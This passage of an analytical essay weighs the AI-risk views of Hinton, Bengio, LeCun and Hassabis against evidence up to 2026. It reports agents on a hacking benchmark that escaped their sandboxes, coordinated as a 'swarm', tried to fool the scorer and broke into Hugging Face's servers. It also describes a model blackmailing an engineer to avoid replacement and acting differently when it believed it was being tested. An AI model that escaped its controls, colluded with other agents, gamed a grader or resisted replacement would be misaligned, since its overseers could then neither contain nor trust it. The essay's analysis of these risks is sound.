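Hassabis got something like that chance on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its most capable models. Hassabis backed it the next day, writing on X that "the details need working through" but that the direction was "correct for meeting this critical moment" (Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reproduces the post). Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) points out that Hassabis made no such commitment for DeepMind. He may not have been able to, since he had given up running DeepMind five weeks earlier.

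Instead he pointed to a plan he had published on 14 July. In that essay he had warned that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them, and that AI might increasingly improve itself, according to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it, the federal government would supervise it, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Infobae describes how it would work:

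- The body would use tests to decide which models count as frontier models.
- Developers would hand these models over up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for cyber-attacks, biological risks, ways round their safeguards and signs of deception.
- Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later a condition of selling the model in the United States.
- The body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if it judged one necessary.

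The power to slow development is the most important part of the proposal. Tests 30 days before release would, like Hinton's drug-style regulator, come too late for a model that does harm during development, but a body with this power could act earlier. Federal backing might also help with competition law, which could otherwise stop rival companies from agreeing to slow down. But the laboratories would fund the body that decides when they must slow down, and LeCun would probably see this as another way for established firms to write their own rules. The seats for open-source developers only partly address that objection.

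An American body also can't slow a Chinese laboratory that doesn't sell in the United States. Hassabis told CNN in 2025 that the world needs an international agreement, but that one was "looking difficult" because of geopolitics. He hoped the need would become clearer as AI grew more sophisticated. Waiting for that would leave little time to negotiate if AGI is close.

Senator Bernie Sanders thought the company heads hadn't gone far enough. He wrote that someone racing towards a cliff hits the brakes rather than just easing off the accelerator, and he wanted a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. Hassabis's plan allows for slowing down but not for the possibility that nobody should build AGI.

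Google also has something to gain from a slower race. It was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hassabis was endorsing the head of Anthropic, in which Google had announced plans to invest up to $40 billion. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because in 2022 he was already urging people not to rush.

### The documentary with Hinton

Hassabis and Hinton both gave interviews for *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, a two-hour documentary by the British director Nick Holt. It premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York in June 2026, and Channel 4 broadcast it in Britain on 12 November. Holt got the title by asking a chatbot for a catchy one, according to New York Theater's *AI* (2026).

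Holt begins with Hinton at home in Canada, picking insects off the windows, then introduces Hassabis as a nine-year-old chess player who says he likes winning. Hinton says his main mission now is to warn people. Hassabis calls AI "the most important technology in human history". Asked near the end whether humanity is doomed, Hinton says he really doesn't know, but adds, "When I'm feeling slightly depressed, I think people are toast", according to TheWrap's *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*.

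The film gives viewers little help in deciding which of the two is right. In Creamer (2026), *BTS*, Holt explains that he chose early on to leave out anything technical and concentrate on character, which left little room for how a machine might come to seek control. The benefits of AI are the main premise of Hassabis's case for building it, but TheWrap's reviewer noticed that Holt spends almost no time on them and refers "only glancingly" to medicine.

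Some critics nevertheless viewed Hassabis favorably. Elements of Madness' *Sarcastically titled documentary* (2026) credits him with good intentions, consistent beliefs and a willingness to answer questions on camera. Musk and Altman gave Holt no interviews, according to Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc*, so they appear mostly in old clips, while Hassabis explains himself.

Much of the film's second hour concerns a harm that has already happened. Megan Garcia describes how her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Holt presents his death as the result of rushing a product out before it was safe. The case is evidence for Hassabis's worry about racing, but it doesn't bear on whether machines will escape human control.

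Hinton gave his Guardian interview before a screening of the film. In the passage quoted in NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*, he criticised other company heads but not Hassabis, his former colleague at Google. This suggests that Hinton thinks better of Hassabis than of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, though he didn't say so.

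## Where the four disagree about machines, and the evidence since 2023

Much of what the four men said on air in 2023 was a forecast, and by late 2026 there was evidence to test some of it. It concerns how soon machines will match people, whether capable systems will act against their makers' wishes, and whether people can decline to build systems they think unsafe.

### How soon machines will match people

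According to Fortune (2023), Hinton credited GPT-4 in May 2023 with only "simple reasoning". That October he said on 60 Minutes that AI might well reason better than people in five years. In June 2023, LeCun told the BBC that human-level AI would take years if not decades. Bengio's range was 5 to 20 years, and Hassabis now expects AGI by early 2034 at the latest. None of these dates has passed. Hinton's comes first, in October 2028. LeCun's forecast could hardly be wrong, since it covers almost any date after 2024.

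The best evidence about the speed of AI progress comes from METR, the organisation that questioned Hinton about his odds in 2024. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a length of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR gave a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months or faster. At that rate a model would manage a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, by the middle of 2027.

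METR can't check this with its current tasks, because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It also corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, but that is only about six weeks of progress at the same rate. The success rate is a bigger limitation. A model that succeeds on half of its two-day jobs can't simply replace the person who does them, because somebody has to find out which jobs it got wrong.

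ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what LeCun says is missing. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

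On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent when it ran with OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra is AGI. A critic could reasonably credit the difference between the scores to OpenAI's engineers, but people also use aids such as notebooks, and the question of when machines will match people is about the whole system.

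By this measure, LeCun's complaint to Axios in May 2026 that AI tools reason poorly was fair, but by September it was much harder to defend.

AI has improved as quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best Tier 4 score was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch corrected errors in many of the problems between the two scores, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

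This makes Hinton's June forecast about surpassing the best mathematicians look cautious, but doesn't confirm it. FrontierMath's problems have definite answers that a computer can check, while the best mathematicians also decide which problems are worth solving. Einstein's achievement lay largely in choosing the right problems, and Fortune reports that Hinton expects machines to come close to it within about 20 years.

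All three tests take place on a computer, and in each of them someone other than the machine sets the task. They therefore don't address LeCun's dishwasher example, since a perfect score in mathematics is no evidence that a machine could load a dishwasher. They also don't settle whether machines are free of what Hassabis calls jaggedness, since an average score can hide elementary mistakes. Hinton's forecast is hard to check even for reasoning, because he didn't say whether machines had to reason better than most people or better than the best.

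Another of LeCun's forecasts looks weaker. In June 2023 he expected something more controllable to replace language models by June 2028. The systems with these high scores are still language models at their core, though developers now train them further by trial and error and surround them with software that lets them act. Those additions have taken language models much further than he led listeners to expect. They are not the world models he described, though he could say they are the beginning of what he wanted.

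### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each one, an AI agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to reach hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox, and meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. It left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products, to see what the models could do.

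Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened, without payment from the company. They read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the trouble to problems that were impossible to solve. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs can't be broken into by the intended route.

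Some agents stuck on such problems discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any problem. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and wrongly expected the scoring program to read their records and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. (Here and below, words like "expected" describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning.) They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

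Agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for the site on the open internet. Over the next few days about 700 agents helped break into the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's scorer did not run the kind of check they feared, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

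Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work on AI safety, calls this the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a person had done them.

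### Did the agents do as they were asked?

LeCun doesn't think the episode reveals much about AI. According to Constantin, he told Fortune that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that he had "zero concerns" about them.

OpenAI's own account supports him on prevention. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. After the agents crashed the software store on 4 July, security staff fixed a flaw and rebuilt the store, which wiped the board. The people in charge did not understand what the board had been for, and tests resumed on 7 July.

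OpenAI's software for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on those tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that models can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

These are the company's own figures, and it had improved the monitor with examples from the incident before testing it on the same incident. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the credentials that let the others in. OpenAI had tested the sandbox too, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. Still, running the monitor would have been an obvious precaution, and LeCun is right that a more careful company would probably have caught this.

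He is wrong about what the agents were asked to do. They were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Records that OpenAI and the investigators later published show many agents recognising that the attack was outside their task, although Fortune (2026) had suggested on 29 July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized", noted that it could be risky, and added "Yet goal solution". A few refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical".

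LeCun would have a stronger argument if he said that the agents did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training reinforced them. Setting the rewards badly is an engineering mistake, but it is also the problem Bengio describes, because the developers did not get what they intended.

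### Whose goals were they?

The records support Bengio's claim that AIs have "their own goals" in the modest sense he meant on CTV, and some support a stronger version. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and started collecting access, information and credentials for what they called the "swarm" or the "collective". Those things are useful for almost any purpose, and in Hinton's argument about subgoals, a search for power would begin with collecting such things.

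Others agreed to wreck or end their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but forgot them when another agent posted "GO" on the board. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating began when it trained agents to work in teams. But nobody at OpenAI had asked agents with separate tasks to form a group or obey one another.

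Even the swarm was trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". At least 96 of the records contained entries that agents had faked, but in every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary, says agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. One example given there of the worst cases is an agent that misleadingly described a malicious change to some software. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some of the remaining agents noted the loss and waited.

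Bengio told the news agency AFP that agents now "have the ability to get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Such break-ins could harm a company even if the agents had no goal beyond a test score, but a takeover would probably require a goal that lasts longer than one test.

### Is it like Three Mile Island?

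Hinton compares the break-in to the accident at Three Mile Island as a sign of what is to come, and the comparison fits the missed warnings well. The accident became serious when a valve stuck open. A similar valve had stuck at another American plant 18 months earlier, and nobody had made sure operators elsewhere learned from it. The comparison also fits the limited damage, since OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

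The break-in was worse than the Three Mile Island accident in one respect, because OpenAI's sandboxes failed, whereas the building around the reactor kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. But the history of nuclear power after 1979 also supports LeCun, who expects AI to become safe in the same way. The industry improved its training and control rooms, and no American power reactor has melted down since.

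Hinton told Channel 4 News that companies should train AI to behave well instead of pursuing its goals regardless of the consequences, according to 24 часа. The records support his concern about persistence. For 198 of the 898 problems, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct solution, and 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the board during the attack were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks as they spent more effort.

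Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed than Hinton. In a personal post she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. From there they could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. The 50% figure is only her impression. The later steps also require agents to deceive people persistently, which these agents didn't try hard to do, though she points out that they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

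The investigators could not determine what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to ask whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, but both questions were outside the scope OpenAI had agreed to. Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, responsible for about 5 percent of the activity, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

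### Tests of self-preservation

The July agents gave no sign of trying to preserve themselves, but some laboratory experiments have found behaviour that looks like self-preservation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which testers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it, and others showing that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs.

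Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model had little choice but to blackmail or accept replacement. With more options available, it preferred to plead with the decision-makers. Hinton found the result frightening anyway. "It wasn't trained to do that," he said, attributing the behavior to all the text the model had absorbed from the internet (Digital Watch). He compared the public to the owner of a cute tiger cub that can already blackmail them. If he is right about the source, the model may have been imitating a familiar plot, but the threat would still hurt the engineer.

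A follow-up by Lynch and colleagues (2025), *Agentic Misalignment*, found similar behaviour in models from several companies. It also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55 percent of runs) than when it wrote that it was being tested (6.5 percent). Good test results may therefore be misleading, which is a problem for LeCun's plan to test systems in a sandbox and correct them.

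Together with the July evidence, these experiments are evidence against a fixed survival instinct. A model protected itself when the role it was playing gave it a reason to continue, and agents ended their own runs when that helped the group. Both fit the idea that staying alive is a subgoal, which a system adopts or drops depending on what it is trying to achieve. This is only partly reassuring, because many long-term goals would give a system a reason to continue.

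### Can people decline to build it?

LeCun says that if a system is unsafe, "you just don't build it", and in 2026 companies did sometimes stop. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model in the attack, paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold, which it said came "at significant cost". Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

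On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused again, halting other tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). No regulator seems to have ordered these decisions, which counts against Hinton's claim that Altman would "rather have the money", although releasing a dangerous product can also lose a company money.

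OpenAI still built GPT-6.1 Astra, though it declined to release it. The model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release, so a policy of shelving unsafe products would not have prevented the break-in. Pausing some tests didn't prevent it either. OpenAI stopped them after the crash on 4 July and restarted them on 7 July, and its agents entered Hugging Face's servers four days later.

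The pauses did not last long either. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that its largest run was still on hold, then restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach its "critical" level of cyber risk, with the model's strongest hacking abilities restricted. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the 20 September escape, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days after that.

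Company heads now talk about pacing the technology. According to reporters' notes reproduced in the blogger Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman said on a visit to Congress that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" and was open to compulsory testing of models before release, depending on the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on a shared standards body, but President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" that same month, according to RTL Today.

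Restraint by one company helps less the sooner others catch up, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If five laboratories each have a 90 percent chance of keeping to a pause and decide independently, the chance that all five keep to it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With ten laboratories it is 35 percent. A common rule with inspections would make full compliance more likely because the decisions would no longer be independent. Bengio has this in mind when he compares AI with nuclear weapons as a problem for treaties.

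The year's events therefore support LeCun on a narrow point, that a laboratory can hold back a system it has found to be unsafe. They also give Bengio more reason to worry about a laboratory that releases such a system. They only weakly support Hassabis's belief that AGI is inevitable, since governments had not yet tried to stop anybody.

### What would change their minds

None of the four appears to have said in advance what observation would make him give up his view, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

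| | How soon | Acting against makers' wishes | Declining to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Progress stalls for years despite much more computing power | A training method keeps agents well behaved even when they think nobody is watching | Companies or governments stop a profitable system before it causes harm |
| Bengio | Machines make no further progress in deliberate reasoning | Agents with impossible tasks reliably stop and say so | Rival countries sign a treaty and inspectors can enforce it |
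| LeCun | A language model learns new household tasks as easily as a child | Agents escape from a sandbox he had judged well built | A laboratory finds a system unsafe and runs it anyway |
| Hassabis | Systems still make elementary mistakes in 2035 | Developers can't correct the failures that tests reveal | A worldwide ban holds for many years |

LeCun comes closest to naming a test with his dishwasher example, though he offered it as an illustration. His explanation of the Hugging Face break-in needs a test more urgently. OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its agents in August, but one of them got round the restrictions in September. LeCun could answer that the new defences were also flawed, and he may be right. But if he treats every escape as proof that the sandbox was badly built, no escape could count as evidence against his explanation.

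Hinton has the best record of acting on evidence, since he changed his mind partly because PaLM passed his test with jokes. Hassabis wants to see a system that makes no elementary mistakes before he accepts that AGI has arrived, but this doesn't show what would persuade him that it is unsafe. New evidence about when human-level AI will arrive might not much change the policies Bengio supports, since he said in 2023 that he would worry even if it were 20 years away.

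Two forecasts come due in 2027. Cotra's is for February, though a hidden foothold would be hard to find if agents were good at hiding it. Hinton expects a disaster like Chernobyl by the end of the year, within 14 months of his interview, according to the headline of 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). If none has happened by then, he will have been wrong about the pace. He also hopes that such a disaster would bring governments to their senses, and he will have been wrong about that if one happens and they carry on as before.

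Hinton's longer-term test is less clear. He expects people to learn within ten years whether they can manage AI, but according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, the failure he described to the Guardian was mass unemployment and a society torn apart by inequality, which could happen without any machine disobeying anyone.

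## Whether prizes and authorship make the warnings credible

Very few television viewers can judge what a model's test score means or why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they have to decide whom to trust. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio were unusually easy to trust. Both had helped to invent deep learning, knew first-hand how it worked, and were warning people about their own life's work. Hinton had given up his post at Google, and Bengio was turning away from years of research into human-level AI. Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award now also agreed about the danger.

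### Speaking against one's own interest

Psychologists have studied why a warning like Hinton's carries weight. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and their colleagues had people read a criminal's opinions on law enforcement. *being human chapter 8 persuasion*, an online textbook chapter from Rozenberg Quarterly, reports that he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement but persuaded hardly any readers when he argued for leniency, as they would expect him to. The chapter attributes this to people's trust in speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

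That trust is partly justified, because someone with a motive to keep quiet will usually speak only if he finds the evidence strong. Speaking is therefore a sign of sincerity, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. Walster and her colleagues measured how far readers changed their minds, which doesn't show whether the speaker was right. A criminal might also want tougher policing because it would remove his rivals, and LeCun suspected a similar motive in the companies that asked for licensing in 2023.

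Hinton most clearly spoke against his own interest in March 2023, when he raised the danger on CBS while still working for Google. He gave his stronger warnings after he left, when he no longer had an employer to embarrass. He was also ready to retire, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger scientist would have. Jacob Coxon had most of his career ahead of him when he resigned from Anthropic at 27 in September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

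Hinton's warning is also flattering to him, because an invention that might end humanity would be one of the most important ever made. His reputation did not obviously suffer either, since he won a Nobel Prize 17 months after leaving Google.

Bengio described a more personal difficulty, telling the BBC that the change of mind was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their identity on doing something useful for humanity. In his post on the psychology of researchers, he wrote that it is hard to accept having been wrong "in the eyes of others", and admitted that he had been racing to build such systems.

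LeCun and Hassabis have spoken against their interests too. LeCun criticised chatbots while Meta, his employer, was spending heavily on them. Hassabis has asked for a body that could delay Google's own models. Anyone who believes Hinton because he spoke against his own interests should give LeCun and Hassabis some credit for the same reason.

### What the founders are experts in

Having helped create AI adds less credibility to a warning than the usual introductions suggest. In a postscript to his annotated *60 Minutes* transcript, Marcus pointed out that the field is generally dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, when Hinton was eight. Hinton did help invent today's neural networks, so he can speak with authority about how they learn and why their makers can't predict everything they will do.

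The warning of extinction goes well beyond that. It involves a forecast of how capable machines will be in ten years. Whether people would hand control to them depends on business, politics and psychology, and whether an engineered virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists. *Rozenberg Quarterly*'s chapter also describes an experiment in which people were more likely to change their opinion when the contrary judgement supposedly came from the poet T. S. Eliot than from a fellow student. They were judging poetry, so Eliot's fame was at least relevant. A prize for work on neural networks is less relevant to most of the steps that would lead from a capable machine to human extinction.

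Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as everybody else. If that holds for predictions about extinction, Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent deserves little more weight than a viewer's own guess, and so does LeCun's confidence that extinction won't happen. The objection is weaker against their claims about how a network works, which they can test.

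Hinton's remark in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists is the usual example of a founder's bad forecast. He expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later hospitals still train them. He was much closer to the truth about how skilled AI would become, and in 2023 he told Pelley that it was "already comparable with radiologists" at reading medical images. Marcus replied that the best results still came from combining the machine's vision with a person's understanding of case files and notes.

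Predicting an AI takeover, like Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiology, involves a leap from what a machine can do to what will happen in the world. The radiology mistake is therefore a reason to distrust his dates for social upheaval, but it doesn't show that he always exaggerates, because he also underrated chatbots until 2023.

Marcus wrote that Hinton is "wrong about some of the science, but right about what's at stake", and praised his bravery in speaking out. He also thinks machines could escape control "because they don't really know what it is they are doing", for example by writing flawed code that people trust. So someone can think Hinton overrates chatbots and still worry about losing control of them.

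### The people who warned earlier

Some critics accepted that the founders were sincere but objected that they had come late and were talking about the wrong danger. Timnit Gebru, who had helped to lead a Google team on AI ethics, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the prejudices they pick up from the web. Google said she had resigned, and she said she had been fired. Hinton's departure was comfortable compared with hers, because she was in mid-career and no prize had yet made her famous.

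Hinton says he concentrates on extinction because people already recognise the other risks, but far fewer people recognised them in 2020. If broadcasters had given Gebru's paper the attention they later gave Hinton, the public might have heard about those risks before companies released chatbots to hundreds of millions of people.

Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, also doubted the substance of the extinction warnings. "A lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis," she told ABC News, according to the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). She described chatbots as "akin to applied statistics", with no capacity for deeper understanding or empathy.

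Her description is relevant to whether chatbots think, but less so to whether they can do damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they understood anything in her sense. Her criticism of the rhetoric was stronger, since Hinton rarely told viewers in 2023 how anyone would die. The complaint about timing is mainly about whom the public listens to. A late warning about a neglected danger can still be correct, so none of this helps a viewer judge how likely extinction is.

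### Goldman's tests

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman asks in *Experts* (2001) how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

Outsiders struggle to judge experts by their arguments, which depend on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can check. He suggests judging indirectly, by noticing whether one expert keeps answering the other's points while the other fails to reply. He warns against trusting quick and polished speakers, since coaching can produce that effect. Television gives viewers few chances to use this method because the four men usually appear alone. Bengio and LeCun did face each other at the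 Munk Debate, and the exchange slightly favours Bengio, because his side had an answer to LeCun's comparison with the turbojet, while LeCun answered the worry about AI's goals with a design that nobody had built.

Viewers can weigh the arguments in much of the dispute without training in mathematics, though. Two examples are whether companies will refrain from building something profitable and whether more intelligent creatures tend to dominate less intelligent ones. The speaker's prizes matter less on such questions.

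Each of the four has won a Turing Award or a Nobel Prize, so credentials don't separate them. Goldman distinguishes knowing the answers in a field from knowing the state of the evidence and what other researchers make of it. Unlike the others, Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, according to International Business Times Australia, and that job requires him to know the evidence and other researchers' views of it very well.

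#### Two against one

The agreement between Hinton and Bengio may look like the strongest evidence, but Goldman shows that a second opinion sometimes adds nothing. Let *W* be the claim that Hinton's warning is right, *h* the fact that Hinton believes it and *b* the fact that Bengio does. A viewer who hears both men should multiply the odds on *W* by

[P(*h* | *W*) / P(*h* | not *W*)] × [P(*b* | *h* and *W*) / P(*b* | *h* and not *W*)].

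The left-hand ratio is the weight of Hinton's opinion. The other ratio is the weight Bengio's agreement adds, and it is greater than 1 only if Bengio is more likely to agree with Hinton when Hinton is right than when he is wrong.

Suppose a viewer gives the warning a 10 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks Hinton is twice as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Hinton's testimony then raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 percent. If Bengio's opinion is independent and carries the same weight, the odds rise to 4 to 9, or 31 percent. If Bengio would have been just as likely to agree with Hinton even if Hinton were wrong, the viewer should stay at 18 percent. LeCun's disagreement, given equal weight, halves the odds, which returns the viewer to 18 percent if Bengio is independent and to 10 percent if he is not.

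Bengio seems at least partly independent of Hinton. He signed the letter calling for a pause more than a month before Hinton left Google, and he explains his change of mind by his own tests of ChatGPT and research on reasoning. But he relies on Hinton's argument about digital copies, and both men were reacting to the same few chatbots. Goldman allows for this kind of case, in which one expert hears another's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees. LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory, so his dissent also suggests that the three men's common training did not force them to agree.

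#### Interests and records

To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Authors reached unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference may arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, but it is large enough to justify asking who pays Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis.

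| | Position in late 2026 | What he could gain if people believe him | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Retired from Google | Attention, and credit for speaking up | Right about neural networks, wrong about radiologists |
| Bengio | University professor; founder of LawZero | Money for LawZero | In 2019 thought human-level AI might take "a very long time"; now expects it much sooner |
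| LeCun | Executive chairman of AMI Labs; university professor | Customers and investors for world models | Right about neural networks; underrated how far language models would go |
| Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet | Sales for Google and rules it can live with | Solved protein structure prediction; his dates for AGI have not yet passed |

Hinton has the weakest financial motive. He has no laboratory to fund, and if he still owns shares in Google, his warnings can only hurt their value. His record is mixed. His radiology forecast was wrong, but he kept working on neural networks for decades while most experts thought them hopeless. The success of neural networks is evidence that he, LeCun and Bengio have good judgement about methods.

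Bengio now has a large institutional interest, because Canada and Germany have promised LawZero money on the premise that the danger is real. The money can't explain his first warning, which came two years before he founded LawZero. It could make him slower to change his mind if the evidence changed, though he admits he may be biased.

LeCun had Meta's business to protect in 2023 and now has his own company, AMI Labs, to promote. He has held the same view in both jobs, but it has suited his interests in both. Investors in AMI Labs are betting that he is right about the limits of language models, and the strongest evidence against him is those models' recent scores. His predictions about what networks can learn from images have been more accurate than his predictions about how capable they would become by learning from text.

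Hassabis has the clearest conflict of interest and the most impressive technical record. Goldman argues that laypeople can recognise expertise when someone gets a hard answer right and the answer can be checked later. His example is an eclipse that astronomers forecast for Santa Fe in 2130, which anyone there will be able to see. A correct answer chosen from a vast number of possibilities, such as a way to land on the moon, is also unlikely to be luck. AlphaFold passes that test, since laboratories can compare its predictions with real proteins. It is evidence that Hassabis can build what he sets out to build. That is some reason to believe his forecasts about AGI, but very little reason to believe he can keep AGI under control.

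Nobody can use Goldman's eclipse test on extinction, because if it happened no one would be left to check the prediction. Viewers can judge the speakers only by nearer forecasts, such as Hinton's prediction that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl will happen by the end of 2027. Even then, a speaker who correctly predicts a large cyber-attack may still be wrong about an AI takeover.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts Goldman's view that laypeople can't settle expert disputes by studying the subject themselves, but denies that comparing the experts reliably gives laypeople better-justified beliefs. The four men's cases support this to some extent. Hassabis has the strongest technical record, but his interests count most against him. Hinton's interests count least against him, but his best-known forecast failed. A viewer who wanted to believe any one of the four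 could choose a test that favoured that man.

### What other researchers think

Viewers can also compare the four with the rest of the field. In September 2026 AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, published the fourth round of a survey it has run since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They answered in December 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face.

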